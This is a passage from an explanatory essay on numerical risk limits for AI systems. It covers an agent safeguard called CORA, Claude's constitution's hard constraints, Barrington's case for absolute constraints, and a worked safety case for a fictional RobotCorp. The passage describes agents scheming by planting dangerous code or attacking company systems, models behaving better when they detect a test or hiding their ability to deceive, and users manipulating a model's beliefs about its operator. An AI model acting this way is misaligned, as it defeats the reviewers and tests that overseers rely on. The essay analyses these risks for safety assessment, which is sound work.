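Feng and colleagues also wrote 150 harmful tasks for 29 common apps, separate from the training and calibration data. On these tasks, harmful steps that ran made up 4.37% of CORA's steps, compared with 3.58% for AutoGLM, an agent without the safeguard. Feng and colleagues defend CORA on the grounds that it let far more steps run, 79.80% against 44.44%. However, some of the reported figures conflict with the paper's definitions. For GPT-5, the reported rate of harm is lower among the steps that ran (0.34%) than among all steps (0.40%), which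 is impossible under those definitions. The comparison between agents is therefore weaker evidence than the test on 1,075 steps.

Phones change, so new steps often won't resemble the labeled ones. If banking apps make up 2% of the labeled steps but 10% of what a user does, the researchers propose counting each labeled banking step five times. This corrects for a different mix of familiar apps, but it can't help with an app missing from the labeled data or a new kind of scam inside a familiar app. Steps in the same task depend on one another, so the researchers keep segments of a task together when they divide the data. At the 5% limit, a task of 20 steps could still contain one harmful step on average, and the researchers leave stronger guarantees for long tasks to future work.

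### Thresholds written in words

A developer can also state a limit in words. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave and plays a central part in training them. In most of the document, Anthropic asks Claude to weigh considerations against one another, but it also sets a few hard constraints that no benefit is supposed to override, such as never helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties.

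Claude's constitution, as published in January 2026, applied its hard constraints only in flagrant cases, where Claude would know it was doing the forbidden thing or think it "quite likely" that it was. In less certain cases, Claude was to use its overall judgment. "Quite likely" is a probability threshold without a number, so one reader might take it to mean 60% and another 90%.

The vagueness matters less than it would in a simple threshold rule, because a risk below the threshold isn't automatically acceptable. A 5% chance of helping someone build a weapon of mass destruction is still an excellent reason to refuse. The same text asked Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send a particular message, and to treat its answer as a policy towards all of them. According to the text, some tasks are dangerous enough to decline even if only one user in a million could use them to harm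 others, while other tasks are fine even if most of the people asking have bad intentions, because those people could do little damage with them. For the worst harms, Claude should therefore usually refuse whether the risk is above or below the threshold. The threshold mainly determines whether a good enough argument could persuade Claude to help.

Refusing also satisfies every hard constraint, because the constraints restrict what Claude does and don't require it to prevent anything. Claude therefore always has an option the constraints permit, unlike the doctor with 30 patients, for whom every option was forbidden.

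*Three ways to make Claude’s constitution better*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the hard constraints "quite extreme" and says the expected behavior in several edge cases is very unclear. One example is a Claude model that has strong reason to believe someone has stolen it and is running it illegally. "Strong reason" is another threshold stated in words, and people have an incentive to manipulate whether the model reaches it. A thief would try to keep the model's suspicion below the threshold, while an ordinary user might try to convince it that its legitimate operator was a thief.

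*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues for absolute constraints without assuming that absolutism is the correct moral theory. Suppose an AI system concludes that it should kill millions of people. Either we would want this, or the system is misaligned, meaning that its goals differ from ours. If we initially put the chance of the first at 1 in a million and the chance of the second at 1 in 100, misalignment is now 10,000 times as likely as the alternative. It is therefore safer to forbid the act outright than to let the system act on its own calculation. The argument is strongest for extreme acts. We can easily imagine wanting a system to lie, so if it concludes that it should lie, that is much weaker evidence of misalignment.

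Barrington recognizes that absolute constraints still need a rule for risk. Under his rule, the system calculates how many violations each option is expected to cause, rounds the result, and uses benefits to choose between options that round to the same number. If it rounds to the nearest hundredth of a killing, a 0.4% risk of killing one person rounds to zero, so a large enough benefit can justify it. A 0.6% risk rounds to 0.01, so the system prefers any option that rounds to zero, whatever the benefits. A 0.4% risk of killing 1,000 people counts as four expected killings, so it does not round to zero. The phrase "quite likely" does not adjust for the size of the disaster, and Anthropic leaves that adjustment to Claude's judgment.

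Rounding also avoids a problem with strict limits. If the only options have a 30.1% and a 30.2% risk of killing someone, both round to 30%, and the system can choose the one that does more good. To prevent splitting, Barrington suggests rounding more finely once a system has taken some risks, which would work much like a risk budget.

### Limits on catastrophic risk

Major AI developers have mostly avoided stating an acceptable probability of catastrophe. In their 2025 safety frameworks, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind set thresholds for what a model can do, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and linked those thresholds to stronger safeguards. Developers can test a capability much more easily than they can estimate the chance of an attack. Under xAI's framework of August 2025, models were to answer fewer than 1 in 20 test requests on restricted subjects,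 but that rate is a poor measure of the chance that an answer leads to a disaster.

Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, agree to estimate the probability and severity of systemic risks and to decide in advance how much risk they will accept. The estimates can be in numbers or in words. The code sets no maximum probability, so companies choose their own limits, which aircraft manufacturers are not allowed to do.

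*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) gives a numerical example using RobotCorp, an invented company that makes robots that work beside people and wants an AI agent to write the robots' software. Its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, has to show that the agent's work over three months has less than a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing unacceptable harm. Unacceptable harm means a death, more than one casualty, or a loss of over $10 million. The case divides the limit as follows.

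| Cause | Limit |
|---|---|
| Human malice | 1 in 20,000 |
| Mistakes by the agent, without malice | 1 in 40,000 |
| Scheming by the agent, without malice | 1 in 40,000 |
| Total | 1 in 10,000 |

Scheming means the agent secretly pursues an aim the company doesn't share. The two 1-in-40,000 limits add up to the 1 in 20,000 allowed for harm without malice. As with the FAA's 100 failure conditions, the sum is reliable only if the list is complete.

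The draft case could allow more risk from scheming than its limit of 1 in 40,000. An agent could scheme by putting dangerous code into the robots or by attacking the company's own systems. The case allows the full 1 in 40,000 for the code alone, plus an unspecified "acceptable residual risk" for the attacks. Barrett and colleagues list as another flaw that nobody has derived the figure of 1 in 10,000. That limit also covers only one company for three months. If 1,000 companies used such an agent at this level of risk, and the risks were independent, the chance of unacceptable harm somewhere would be 9.5% every three months.

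RobotCorp can't rely on the developer's safety case alone. Google DeepMind argued that scheming by its model could not cause severe harm inside Google. That argument depended on Google's oversight, which a customer doesn't get with the model, and reviewers took "severe" to mean losses of more than $1 billion, which is 100 times RobotCorp's threshold.

### Estimating such small risks

Direct testing quickly becomes impractical as the target probability falls. For a target of one in a million, CORA's formula would need at least 999,999 labeled steps, with no harmful ones below the cut-off. Catastrophes are also too rare and too dangerous to count in trials, so developers have to multiply probability estimates for separate stages, as aircraft engineers do.

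Suppose RobotCorp thinks there is a 10% chance that its agent will try to plant dangerous code, and that the robots' physical safety mechanisms would stop 99% of the resulting harm. To keep the risk below 1 in 40,000, reviewers can miss at most 2.5% of the attempts, since

10% × 2.5% × 1% = 1 in 40,000.

If the reviewers caught all of about 120 planted test attacks, the company could have 95% confidence in that rate. The physical mechanisms would add no protection if they failed in exactly the cases that the reviewers missed. The reviewers could then miss at most 0.025% of attacks, and the company would need about 12,000 test attacks to have the same confidence.

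These tests measure the reviewers, and the 10% is still a guess. A model that recognizes a test may also behave better during it, or hide how well it can deceive people. Barrett and colleagues list both possibilities among the unresolved objections to evidence that a model can't scheme. They add that several checking tools may all miss the same faults and so catch no more than one tool would.

The argument behind a small number can be wrong as well. Suppose a safety case calculates a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that its reasoning contains a serious error, and the true risk would then be 1 in 1,000. The overall risk is

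99% × 0.000001 + 1% × 0.001 = about 1 in 91,000,

and almost all of it comes from the possible error. Improving the original calculation would hardly change this figure. A second safeguard that doesn't depend on the same reasoning could reduce it substantially.

A numerical limit can be useful even to a company that can't show it has met the limit. RobotCorp's team had to say which harms counted, which safeguards were supposed to prevent them, and what evidence was missing. The team found that it couldn't justify using the agent as first planned, so it narrowed the plan and added safeguards. It also changed the decision from whether to deploy the agent to whether to pay for developing and testing the safeguards.
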